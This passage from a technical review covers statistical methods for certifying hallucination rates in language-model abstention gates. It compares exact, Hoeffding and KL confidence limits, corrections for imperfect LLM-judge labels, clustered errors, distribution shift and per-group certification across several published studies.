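| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 100 | 65.5% | 4.3% | 93 | 48.8% |
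| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 100 | 57.2% | 4.3% | 11 | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 23.9% | 66 | 17.6% | 4.0% | 0 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 100 | 39.1% | 4.1% | 0 | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 14 | 4.1% | 5.5% | 0 | – |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | 0 | – | – | 0 | – |

The exact limit certified four models that Hoeffding's limit rarely or never certified. For the models that both limits certified, the exact limit allowed many more answers. Leaving out splits with no certificate inflates some answer rates. Counting those splits as 0% answered lowers the average for Qwen2.5-3B from 17.6% to 11.6%.

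The spread of the test results gives an estimate of how often the gates exceeded their target. Five models passed in every split with room to tighten further. For these models, at a 10% target, the exact limit gave average test error rates of 9.0% to 9.2%, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, between 10% and 13% of splits exceeded the target, close to the 12% expected from a valid limit. Hoeffding's limit gave averages of 7.4% to 8.0% for the same models, and by the same estimate fewer than 1% of splits exceeded the target.

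The results for Vicuna look worse. Vicuna-13B received a certificate in only 14 splits, and its average test error in those splits was 5.5%, above the target. On TriviaQA, Vicuna-7B received one certificate at the 5% target, with a test error of 5.7%. These results are compatible with 95% confidence, which does not limit how often a passing gate has an error rate above the target. When few splits pass, the passing splits tend to have unusually few errors in the calibration half. Both halves come from the same fixed pool, so the errors missing from the calibration half are in the test half, and the gap between the halves is larger than it would be with new test questions.

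In *COIN*, Wang and colleagues also compared the exact and Hoeffding limits on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They set δ to 0.05, repeated each test 100 times and by default used half the questions for calibration. The average test error stayed below the target with both limits and was closer to it with the exact limit.

Their measure of usefulness, called power, is the share of all correct answers that the gate lets through. A trial counts as zero if its test error rate exceeds the target. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with a 25% target, power was 92% with Hoeffding's limit and 79% with the exact limit. The exact limit is never above Hoeffding's, so on the same split the gate it selects lets through every answer that the Hoeffding gate does, and perhaps more. It can have lower power only if it scores zero in some trials. If both limits used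 the same splits and δ, a 13-point difference requires at least 13 such trials out of 100. This is again close to what a valid limit should produce with equal halves, so the lower power mostly reflects the penalty for exceeding the target in a noisy test. Wang and colleagues instead take such results as evidence that a different limit can let through more correct answers.

In the *COIN* tests, the average test error fell further below the target when less calibration data was used. For Qwen2.5-14B with a 15% target, reducing the calibration share from half the questions to a tenth lowered the error from 12.6% to 10.2% on TriviaQA and from 14.2% to 13.1% on CommonsenseQA. This happens because fewer labels widen the confidence margin, so the gate has to be stricter. These results do not extend to strict targets such as 5%, where a small calibration set may not support any certificate.

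### Three reasons for declining a question

A gate can decline many questions because the model makes too many errors, because the score does not identify them well, or because the confidence limit is conservative. The model's error rate sets a minimum abstention rate that no score or amount of calibration data can reduce.

Let μ be the model's error rate with no gate, and let α be the target among given answers. The best possible gate would decline only questions that the model gets wrong. If it declines a share d of all questions, its error rate is

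(μ − d)/(1 − d).

For this to be at most α, the gate must decline at least

d = (μ − α)/(1 − α),

provided that μ is above α. For μ = 24% and α = 10%, this floor is 15.6%. Out of 1,000 questions with 240 wrong answers, a perfect gate would have to decline 156, leaving 84 errors in 844 answers. The floor is slightly higher than the difference between 24% and 10% because every abstention also reduces the number of answers in the denominator. If the target applied to wrong answers as a share of all questions, the floor would be exactly 14%.

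Dong and Shinnou's results for Qwen2.5-3B on CommonsenseQA can be used to roughly separate the three causes. The model's error rate with no gate is 23.9%, so a gate must decline at least 15.4% of questions to meet a 10% target. The gate set by the exact limit declined 37.7% and had an average test error of 9.0%. Interpolating between the published results suggests that a gate with an error rate of exactly 10% would decline about 32%. The table uses this estimate to separate the effect of the score from that of the limit.

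| Reason for abstaining | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Floor set by the model's errors | 15% |
| Score mixes right and wrong answers | about 17% |
| Exact limit's allowance for chance | about 6% |
| Further abstentions with Hoeffding's limit | 12% |

More calibration labels would reduce only the abstentions caused by the limit, which are at most about 6% of questions in this example if the operator already uses the exact limit. A perfect score would prevent abstentions on another 17% of questions. Reducing the 15% floor requires a more accurate model or a less strict target.

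The score can matter more than the model's overall accuracy. In the table for the 5% target, Llama-3.1-8B has a higher error rate than Qwen2.5-3B and a higher floor (23% against 20%). Yet the exact limit certified Llama in every split and let it answer 39% of questions, while Qwen2.5-3B often failed certification and answered 18% when it passed. Semantic entropy evidently identifies a much larger group of reliable answers for Llama than for Qwen2.5-3B.

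When a gate is not certified, any of the three causes could be responsible. In Dong and Shinnou's comparison at the 5% target, Hoeffding's limit never certified Llama-3.1-8B, while the exact limit always did with the same model and score. Their description of an unattainable target as a limitation of the model and its score is therefore sometimes wrong. Operators who get no certificate should check the limit before replacing the model.

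### Average risk and high-probability guarantees

Conformal risk control, the method behind the average-risk guarantee of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, allows a looser gate than a certificate does. For wrong answers, its condition is

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of wrong answers among all n calibration questions, including those that the gate declined. The loosest threshold that satisfies this condition keeps the average true rate at or below α.

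With 1,000 questions and a target of wrong answers on at most 5% of them, the rule allows 49 wrong answers, while the exact 95% limit allows 38. If the scores have no ties and the operator loosens the gate until one more step would admit the 50th wrong answer, the true rate averaged over calibration sets is 50/1,001, or just under 5%. But in about 48% of calibration sets the true rate is above 5%, because a gate with a true rate of exactly 5% makes 49 or fewer errors that often. An operator with many separately calibrated systems may care mainly about the average, but an operator with only one has an almost even chance of missing the target.

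Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues compared this method with a Bernoulli KL limit in 2024. They used Google's 2023 model Gemini Pro and 1,000 TriviaQA questions, 200 of which they kept for testing. They drew calibration sets of 10 to 800 questions from the rest, ten times at each size, and set δ to 0.05 for the KL limit. As a baseline, they chose thresholds by the observed rate alone. The table shows results for a 10% target, with a score based on how many of ten further answers agree with the first. The error rates are averages and give wrong answers as a share of all questions.

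| Calibration questions | Observed rate: error | Answer rate | Average control: error | Answer rate | KL limit: error | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.8% | 65.3% | 8.9% | 48.9% | 11.0% | 55.6% |
| 25 | 8.6% | 42.5% | 4.9% | 23.0% | 7.2% | 37.6% |
| 100 | 8.1% | 43.2% | 7.3% | 35.2% | 8.1% | 42.9% |
| 800 | 7.2% | 35.7% | 7.1% | 34.7% | 7.0% | 32.9% |

With only 10 calibration questions, the observed-rate rule and the KL limit both exceeded the 10% target on average. The KL gate should have declined everything, because the published formula gives a limit of 34% even with no errors in 10 questions. The formula needs at least 47 error-free questions to certify a 10% target, so the KL results for 10 and 25 questions cannot come from the rule as stated. The results for average control fit their rule. With a 5% target on another dataset, that rule needs at least 19 calibration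 questions, and the published gates declined everything at 10 and 15 questions and began answering at 20.

At 800 questions the three methods perform almost identically. The observed-rate rule targets 10% on the calibration data but averaged 7.2% on the test questions. The test questions may have been a little easier, since a rate measured on 200 questions has a standard error of about two points. Averages over ten draws also cannot show whether the KL limit held in 95% of cases. The observed-rate rule did worse in the biomedical tests by Phillips and colleagues, where it missed strict targets.

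Whether the error rate is measured over all questions or only those answered matters even more. At 800 questions, the KL gate met its 10% target, with wrong answers to 7.0% of all questions. But it answered only 32.9% of the questions, so about 21% of its answers were wrong.

The experiment also shows that a coarse score can cause abstention. One version of the score counted how many of the ten further answers agreed, so it could take only eleven values. With 300 or more calibration questions, the gates using this count declined every question at the 10% target, apparently because even full agreement left too many errors. The table instead uses the expected number of matches, calculated from the model's probabilities. This score can take any value between 0 and 10, so a gate can require slightly more confidence without declining every question.

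### Extending a certified gate

The stability-compensated method of Wang and colleagues certifies an anchor with 95% confidence, then loosens the gate under a guarantee that holds only on average. The 95% confidence applies only to the anchor's margin, so the final threshold can miss the target more than 5% of the time.

The tests covered four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each of the 100 repetitions used 10% of the questions to choose candidate thresholds, 35% to certify the anchor, 25% to set the final threshold and 30% for testing. For CommonsenseQA, this meant 3,834 questions for the anchor, 2,738 for the final threshold and 3,288 for testing. The targets ranged from 5% to 30%, and δ was 0.05 for each certificate.

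The table shows some results at a 20% target. Each cell gives the answer rate, then the error rate among given answers. The linear-constraint method is the earlier one that adds up points for right and wrong answers. The extended gate uses the less conservative of the two new formulas.

| Data and model | Error rate with no gate | Linear constraints | Anchor | Extended gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
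| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 100.0% / 16.0% | 67.3% / 5.4% | 77.5% / 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-32B | 4.7% | 99.9% / 4.7% | 93.3% / 2.6% | 99.9% / 4.7% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.0% | 63.8% / 20.2% | 37.2% / 9.9% | 39.0% / 10.4% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 34.7% / 19.9% | 0.4% / 12.2% | 0.4% / 12.2% |

On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B meets the 20% target without a gate, so the abstention floor is zero. With the extended gate, it still abstained on more than a fifth of the questions, mostly because Wang and colleagues chose the anchor with the largest certified margin rather than the one that allows the most answers. When they chose the loosest anchor that passed, the model answered 99.97% of questions with an error rate of 16.0%. On TriviaQA, the same change raised Qwen2.5-32B's answer rate from 39% to 53%.

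The low answer rates on TriviaQA are partly unavoidable. Qwen2.5-7B gets 54.7% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect gate would have to decline 43% of questions to meet the target. The linear-constraint method declined 65%, and the extended gate declined almost all of them because its anchor was certified in only 2 of 100 repetitions. The uncertainty scores were not obviously worse on TriviaQA, where the chance that a wrong answer scored higher than a right one was between 79% and 84%, compared with between 80% and 85% on CommonsenseQA.

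Replacing the KL limits with Hoeffding limits lowered the answer rate by one to two percentage points for most of the CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA models that could be certified regularly. But for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, the rate fell from 23.3% to 3.2%, because that model's certified margin was already very small and the slightly looser limit eliminated it in most repetitions.

The answers added by extending the gate were much less reliable than the anchor's. For Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, 23.4% of the added answers were wrong, above the 20% target. The overall error rate was only 7.8% because the anchor's answers were much more accurate than required. This is consistent with the guarantee, but users who receive the added answers get lower accuracy than the target suggests.

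The linear-constraint method answered the most questions. On TriviaQA, its error rates for the four models were between 19.9% and 20.2%, which is too close to the target to leave a margin for an unlucky calibration set. In the artificial example where the method misses its target even on average, it misses only slightly, with an error rate of 20.8% for a 20% target and 25 calibration questions.

Wang and colleagues also ran two versions of Learn then Test, which gives a high-probability guarantee for the final threshold itself. Both versions answered more questions than the new extended gate in 51 of the 60 combinations of dataset, model and target, the same number in three and fewer in six.

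In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also tested the KL limits on simulated data, where the true rates are known. They ran eleven settings with 1,000 datasets each and checked every candidate threshold. In each setting, at most 2 of the 1,000 datasets had any limit that was too low, although a δ of 0.05 allows 50. This low failure rate again shows how conservative the limits are. The same check isn't possible on real question sets because their true rates are unknown.

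### Which results can be compared?

The TriviaQA results cannot be compared across studies because the studies use different tests of correctness. Dong and Shinnou accept an answer if its similarity to the reference is at least 0.6, and by this test Qwen2.5-7B is wrong on 12.5% of questions. In their stability-compensated paper, Wang and colleagues require an exact match after normalising the text, and the same model is wrong on 54.7%. The prompts and selection of questions may also differ. Meeting a 20% target requires no abstention in the first study, but in the second the model must abstain on at least 43% of questions.

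The two studies can be roughly compared on CommonsenseQA because its answers are option letters. Qwen2.5-14B has an error rate of about 16.5% in *COIN* and 16.8% in Dong and Shinnou's study. At a 15% target with the exact limit, *COIN* reports a power of 85%, while Dong and Shinnou report an answer rate of 95.9%. Power and answer rate are different measures, but the two results may come from nearly the same gate. If one in eight trials in *COIN* counted as zero power, the other trials kept about 97% of the correct answers, which corresponds to an answer rate of about 94%.

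For Qwen2.5-7B, the error rate without a gate was 21.2% in Dong and Shinnou's study and 19.6% in the stability-compensated paper. At a 20% target, the exact limit gave an answer rate of 97.0%, while the extended gate gave 67.2% with its default anchor and 93.1% with its loosest. The two studies used different scores and amounts of calibration data, so the gap between 97.0% and 93.1% means little. The much larger gap with the default anchor agrees with the stability-compensated paper's own comparison between anchors.

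None of these experiments tests Wilson limits. *COIN* and Dong and Shinnou use exact and Hoeffding limits, the stability-compensated paper uses KL and Hoeffding limits, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use KL, Hoeffding–Bentkus and empirical Bernstein limits (the last estimates the variance from the data). The 528-question audit of the information-budget gate appears to report a Wilson interval but did not test how often such intervals contain the true rate. With about 4,000 accepted answers, as in the larger CommonsenseQA tests, a Wilson limit would differ from the exact one by about a hundredth of a percentage point and would nearly always select the same gate. A useful experiment would need much smaller calibration sets, with perhaps 50 to 400 accepted answers, and a large separate test set to measure how often the selected gate misses its target.

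## What the labels and the sampling must satisfy

The exact limit of 4.82% for 12 errors in 400 answers is valid only if the labels are right, the errors are independent, and the validation questions come from the same source as the questions users will ask. Even if these assumptions hold, the certificate covers only the average error rate. The limit is only 0.18 percentage points below the 5% target, so a small failure of any assumption can invalidate the certificate.

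### Labels that miss hallucinations

Checking answers by hand is slow, so operators often have a judge model label them. Suppose the judge misses one hallucination in five and never flags a right answer. The 12 errors it finds then imply about 15 actual errors, and the 4.82% limit applies only to the rate of detected hallucinations. Dividing by 0.8 gives a limit of 6.0% on the true rate, which is above the 5% target, so the gate fails. With this judge, certifying 5% requires at most 9 detected errors in 400 answers. A count of 12 would pass only if the judge caught at least 96.4% of hallucinations.

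Judges also raise false alarms. Let s be the share of hallucinations that the judge flags (its sensitivity), f the share of right answers that it flags (one minus its specificity), and v the share of all given answers that it flags. Then

v = s·R + f·(1 − R), so R = (v − f)/(s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models. (They treat right answers as the positive class, so their sensitivity is 1 − f here.)

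When hallucinations are rare, most answers are right, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false flags. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with human labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After the researchers discarded some disputed items, the judge missed 0.46% of the wrong answers but flagged 8.5% of the right ones. With 12 wrong answers in 400, such a judge would flag about 45 answers, about 33 of them right. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports figures for answers about statutes that imply a judge missed 3% of the wrong answers and flagged 15% of the right ones, some of which were only underspecified.

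Errors in that direction block certificates but do not create false ones. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judges on human-rights violations, three of the four judges erred the other way, missing violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three judges did better when they were given the source document. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, were 0.19 to 0.22 without it and 0.34 to 0.48 with it.

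The operator needs to know the judge's sensitivity separately, because a bound on its overall error rate does not guarantee that it catches hallucinations. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to calibrate a judge that abstains when unsure, so that at most a chosen share of its verdicts are wrong, with confidence 1 − δ. But if 3% of a gate's answers are wrong, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 3% and would meet a 5% limit while missing every hallucination.

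The sensitivity is an estimate, so the limit on the hallucination rate must account for its uncertainty. Suppose the figure of 80% came from 50 known hallucinations, of which the judge caught 40. At 97.5% confidence each, the exact lower limit on the sensitivity is 66% and the upper limit on the detected rate is 5.18%. By the union bound, both hold with at least 95% confidence, and dividing the second by the first gives a limit of 7.8% on the hallucination rate. If the judge had caught 400 out of 500, the limit would be 6.8%. The operator can ignore false alarms, since they only make the limit more conservative.

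To find 50 hallucinations at a rate of 3%, people would have to check about 1,700 randomly chosen answers, and that many labels would be enough to certify the gate without a judge. Hallucinations are more common among the answers that the gate withholds, but the judge may be better at spotting those than the confident errors that get through.

Human labels have errors too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that first-pass annotators missed factual errors that adjudicators later confirmed. Adding a language-model judge gave the adjudicators more candidate errors to review. On about 9% of examples in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two judges agreed with each other but not with the dataset's human label. If annotators miss one hallucination in ten, the running case's limit rises to 5.4%.

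### A few human labels and many machine labels

A better design has people label a random sample of answers while the judge labels the same sample and many more. *Noisy but Valid* turns this into a test. It first converts the target h* into the share of answers the judge would flag if the hallucination rate were exactly h*:

h′ = f + (s − f)·h*.

The gate passes if the judge's flagged share v is below

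h′ − z·√[h′(1−h′)/n + h*²·s(1−s)/n_wrong + (1−h*)²·f(1−f)/n_right],

where n is the number of answers in the large judged set, and n_wrong and n_right count the wrong and right answers in the human sample. The three terms under the root allow for chance in the judged set, in the estimate of s and in the estimate of f.

For example, suppose people label the running case's 400 answers and find 12 wrong. The judge flags 11 of those 12 and 4 of the 388 right answers, then labels another 10,000 answers. For a 5% target, h′ is 5.6% and the cutoff is 4.5%, which corresponds to a corrected hallucination rate of 3.8%. With only the 400 human labels, the observed rate can be at most 3.0%.

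However, this test does not give the exact guarantee of a binomial limit. *Noisy but Valid* claims finite-sample control of false certification, but its theorem bounds that risk by the intended level plus an unstated constant divided by the square root of the number of human-labelled failures. With 12 failures, the added term is 0.29 times the constant, so unless the constant is small, the bound is well above an intended risk of 5%. The paper acknowledges that its normal approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare and suggests Clopper–Pearson limits for future work.

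Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the labels without estimating s and f. It takes the judge's rate on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the small one. In the example, the judge flagged 15 answers where people found 12 errors, so PPI subtracts 0.75 percentage points. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than the sensitivity correction in large samples. They also show that optimally tuned PPI++ reaches the lowest possible variance for yes/no labels.

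Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels such a design is worth:

n / [1 − C·(1 − n/N)],

where people label n of N answers and C is the squared correlation between human and judge labels. In the example C is about 0.66, so the 400 human labels are worth about 1,100. With the sensitivity correction, they would be worth about 700.

A weaker judge can make the sensitivity correction worse than human labelling alone. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the correction to help, assuming unlimited judge labels. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers and the hallucination rate is 3%, the judge must be at least 97.3% accurate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' responses, met that benchmark's condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

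Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels, chosen at random, and a judge tuned on separate data. Thirty labels are too few to certify a low hallucination rate. At a 3% rate, a random sample of 30 answers has a 40% chance of containing no hallucinations, in which case it can't be used to measure how many the judge misses. Perfect agreement between the judge and the human labels on a small sample is a similar problem, because PPI then treats the judge as perfect. To avoid this, Arawjo suggests adding one artificial miss and one artificial false alarm to the labelled data.

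Judge labels need the correction even when their agreement with human labels is high. In Arawjo's simulations of comparisons between systems, uncorrected judge labels with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 could still give false positives about 37% of the time. The exact limit on human labels is still the safest choice for a certificate close to its target.

### Several questions about one document

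Validation questions often come in groups, such as five questions about one contract. If the system misreads the contract, several of the answers may be wrong together. Let ρ be the correlation between errors on two answers about the same document, and m the number of answers per document. The variance of the error count is then larger than the binomial variance by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

which Leslie Kish called the design effect. It follows from adding up the covariances: each answer has its own variance and a covariance of ρ times that variance with each of the m − 1 others in its group.

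With m = 5 answers per document and a within-document correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 400 answers are equivalent to about 180 independent ones. At the same observed rate of 3%, the upper limit rises from 4.82% to about 6.0%. If ρ were 1, each document would count as one observation, and the effective sample size would be 80.

Ignoring the correlation makes false certification more likely. Suppose each of 80 documents has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution with a mean of 5% and a spread that gives ρ = 0.3. The gate then makes 12 or fewer errors in 400 answers about 12% of the time, compared with 3.6% if errors are independent. To keep the risk below 5%, the operator could allow at most 9 errors.

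The operator can also estimate the correlation from the labels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors. For every pair of answers in the same group, the method multiplies their deviations from the average score and adds the product to the usual variance formula. If the answers in a group tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

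This works poorly with few groups or few errors. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups and says that with 11 to 20, tests with a nominal 5% error rate are wrong 8% to 12% of the time. If the sample contains no errors, every deviation is zero, so the standard error is zero too, as with the Wald interval. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method for small clustered samples and included a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy.

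The problem is easier to avoid when collecting the data. Drawing two answers from each of 200 documents lowers the design effect to 1.3, which makes the sample equivalent to about 310 independent answers. Drawing one answer from each of 400 documents would give 400 independent answers. Keeping one answer from each of the original 80 documents restores independence, but with only 80 answers the exact test allows no errors. Asking the same question several times does not help, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error.

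### When the questions or the system change

A certificate applies to questions from the same source as the validation set. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) makes the corresponding assumption for its own guarantee, that the calibration prompts and the new prompt are exchangeable. Deployment breaks this assumption when users ask about new topics, someone updates the documents that the system retrieves, or a provider replaces the model.

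Suppose that 360 of the 400 answers in the running case concern common topics, with 4 errors, and 40 concern an obscure topic, with 8 errors. The observed error rates are 1.1% and 20%. The obscure topic makes up 10% of the validation answers. If its share rises to 30% in deployment and the rates within each group stay the same, the overall rate rises from 3% to 6.8%. The overall rate passes 5% when the obscure topic's share reaches about 21%.

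Reweighting can correct for this kind of change. The operator counts each answer on the obscure topic three times and each of the others 0.78 times, to match the new shares. This requires an estimate of the shares in deployment but no new labels. However, the result then depends heavily on the 40 obscure-topic answers, and the effective sample size falls from 400 to about 280. The exact limit also no longer applies, because the weighted total is not a binomial count. A simple alternative is to compute a 97.5% limit for each group, here 36% for the obscure topic and 2.8% for the rest, and combine them in the new proportions. This gives a valid but loose limit of 12.7%.

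Reweighting cannot correct for a topic that was absent from the validation set, or for a change in the error rate within a group, which a new model or a new set of documents may cause. The operator then needs fresh labels and a new certificate.

The risk of a false certificate grows with repeated certification. If an operator certifies every month on 400 new answers, and the true rate is always just above 5%, the chance of at least one false certificate in a year is about 36%. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the operator can use a δ of 0.42% each month, which reduces the number of errors allowed per month from 12 to 8.

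Between certifications, a judge can label deployment answers cheaply. Lee and colleagues show that the sensitivity correction remains unbiased when the hallucination rate changes, provided that s and f stay the same. PPI becomes biased under the same change. For example, the judge that misses one hallucination in five and raises no false alarms flags 4% of answers when the true rate is 5%, and 8% when it rises to 10%. Dividing 8% by 0.8 gives the correct 10%, but PPI adds the old difference of one percentage point and gives 9%. The sensitivity correction is therefore better for tracking this kind of change, despite its larger variance.

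The judge's error rates may change too. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f for judges on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, s − f was 0.64 on mathematics answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 on those from Qwen 2.5 7B, but 0.18 and 0.53 on their biology answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but a correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models estimated it to be about 22 points lower. An operator who changes the model should therefore remeasure the judge's error rates on the new model's answers.

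Having people continue to label a small random sample of answers avoids dependence on the judge. The betting method for upper limits can be reversed to raise an alarm from these labels. The operator sets a score to 1 when a new version goes live, doubles it after each wrong answer, multiplies it by 0.947 (0.90/0.95) after each right one, and raises the alarm if it reaches 20. If the true hallucination rate never exceeds 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks the score.

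If the new version has a hallucination rate of 10%, the alarm takes about 145 labelled answers on average. Detecting a rise to 6% would take about 3,000, even with stakes set for that rate. Sampling can therefore catch a large deterioration fairly quickly, but users will already have received wrong answers by then, and the absence of an alarm does not certify the new version.

### One average, two groups

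The certificate covers only the average, so the gap between 1.1% on common topics and 20% on the obscure one is a problem even if nothing changes in deployment. If the true rate for the obscure topic were 5%, fewer than one in a thousand samples of 40 answers would contain 8 or more errors.

Gaps this large do occur. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law school graduate checked the laws and precedents that language models cited in written exam answers, and found that 14.8% of the laws and 66.9% of the precedents were hallucinated. The combined rate of about 22% overstates the rate for laws and greatly understates the rate for precedents.

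To certify each group separately, the operator has to treat it as its own validation set. The 40 answers on the obscure topic could not certify a 5% target even if all were correct, because 95% confidence takes at least 59. To be 95% confident that the certificates for ten groups all hold, the operator can give each group a δ of 0.5%. Each group then needs at least 104 answers, all correct, for a total of 1,040.

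Realistic plans need far more answers. With ten groups, an 80% chance of certifying a group whose true hallucination rate is 2.5% requires roughly 700 answers per group, or 7,000 in total, compared with 361 for one overall certificate. If the model answers 40% of questions, collecting 7,000 answers requires asking more than 17,000 questions.

Holm's method, which *evalci* offers for comparing models across parts of a benchmark, certifies every group that an equal division of δ would, and sometimes more, with the same overall risk. To apply it to certificates, the operator calculates each group's exact binomial probability at the target rate and sorts these from smallest to largest. The first must be at most δ/K, where K is the number of groups, the second at most δ/(K − 1), and so on until one fails.

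As with thresholds, the operator has to fix the groups before seeing the labels. If the operator had planned the two groups in advance, the common topics would pass easily, with a limit of 2.8% at 97.5% confidence. The gate could then answer questions on those topics and decline questions on the obscure one until there are enough labels to test a stricter threshold for it.

Each group can also contain smaller groups with different error rates. Reporting a rate for each smaller group gives users more relevant figures but leaves fewer labels to estimate each rate.
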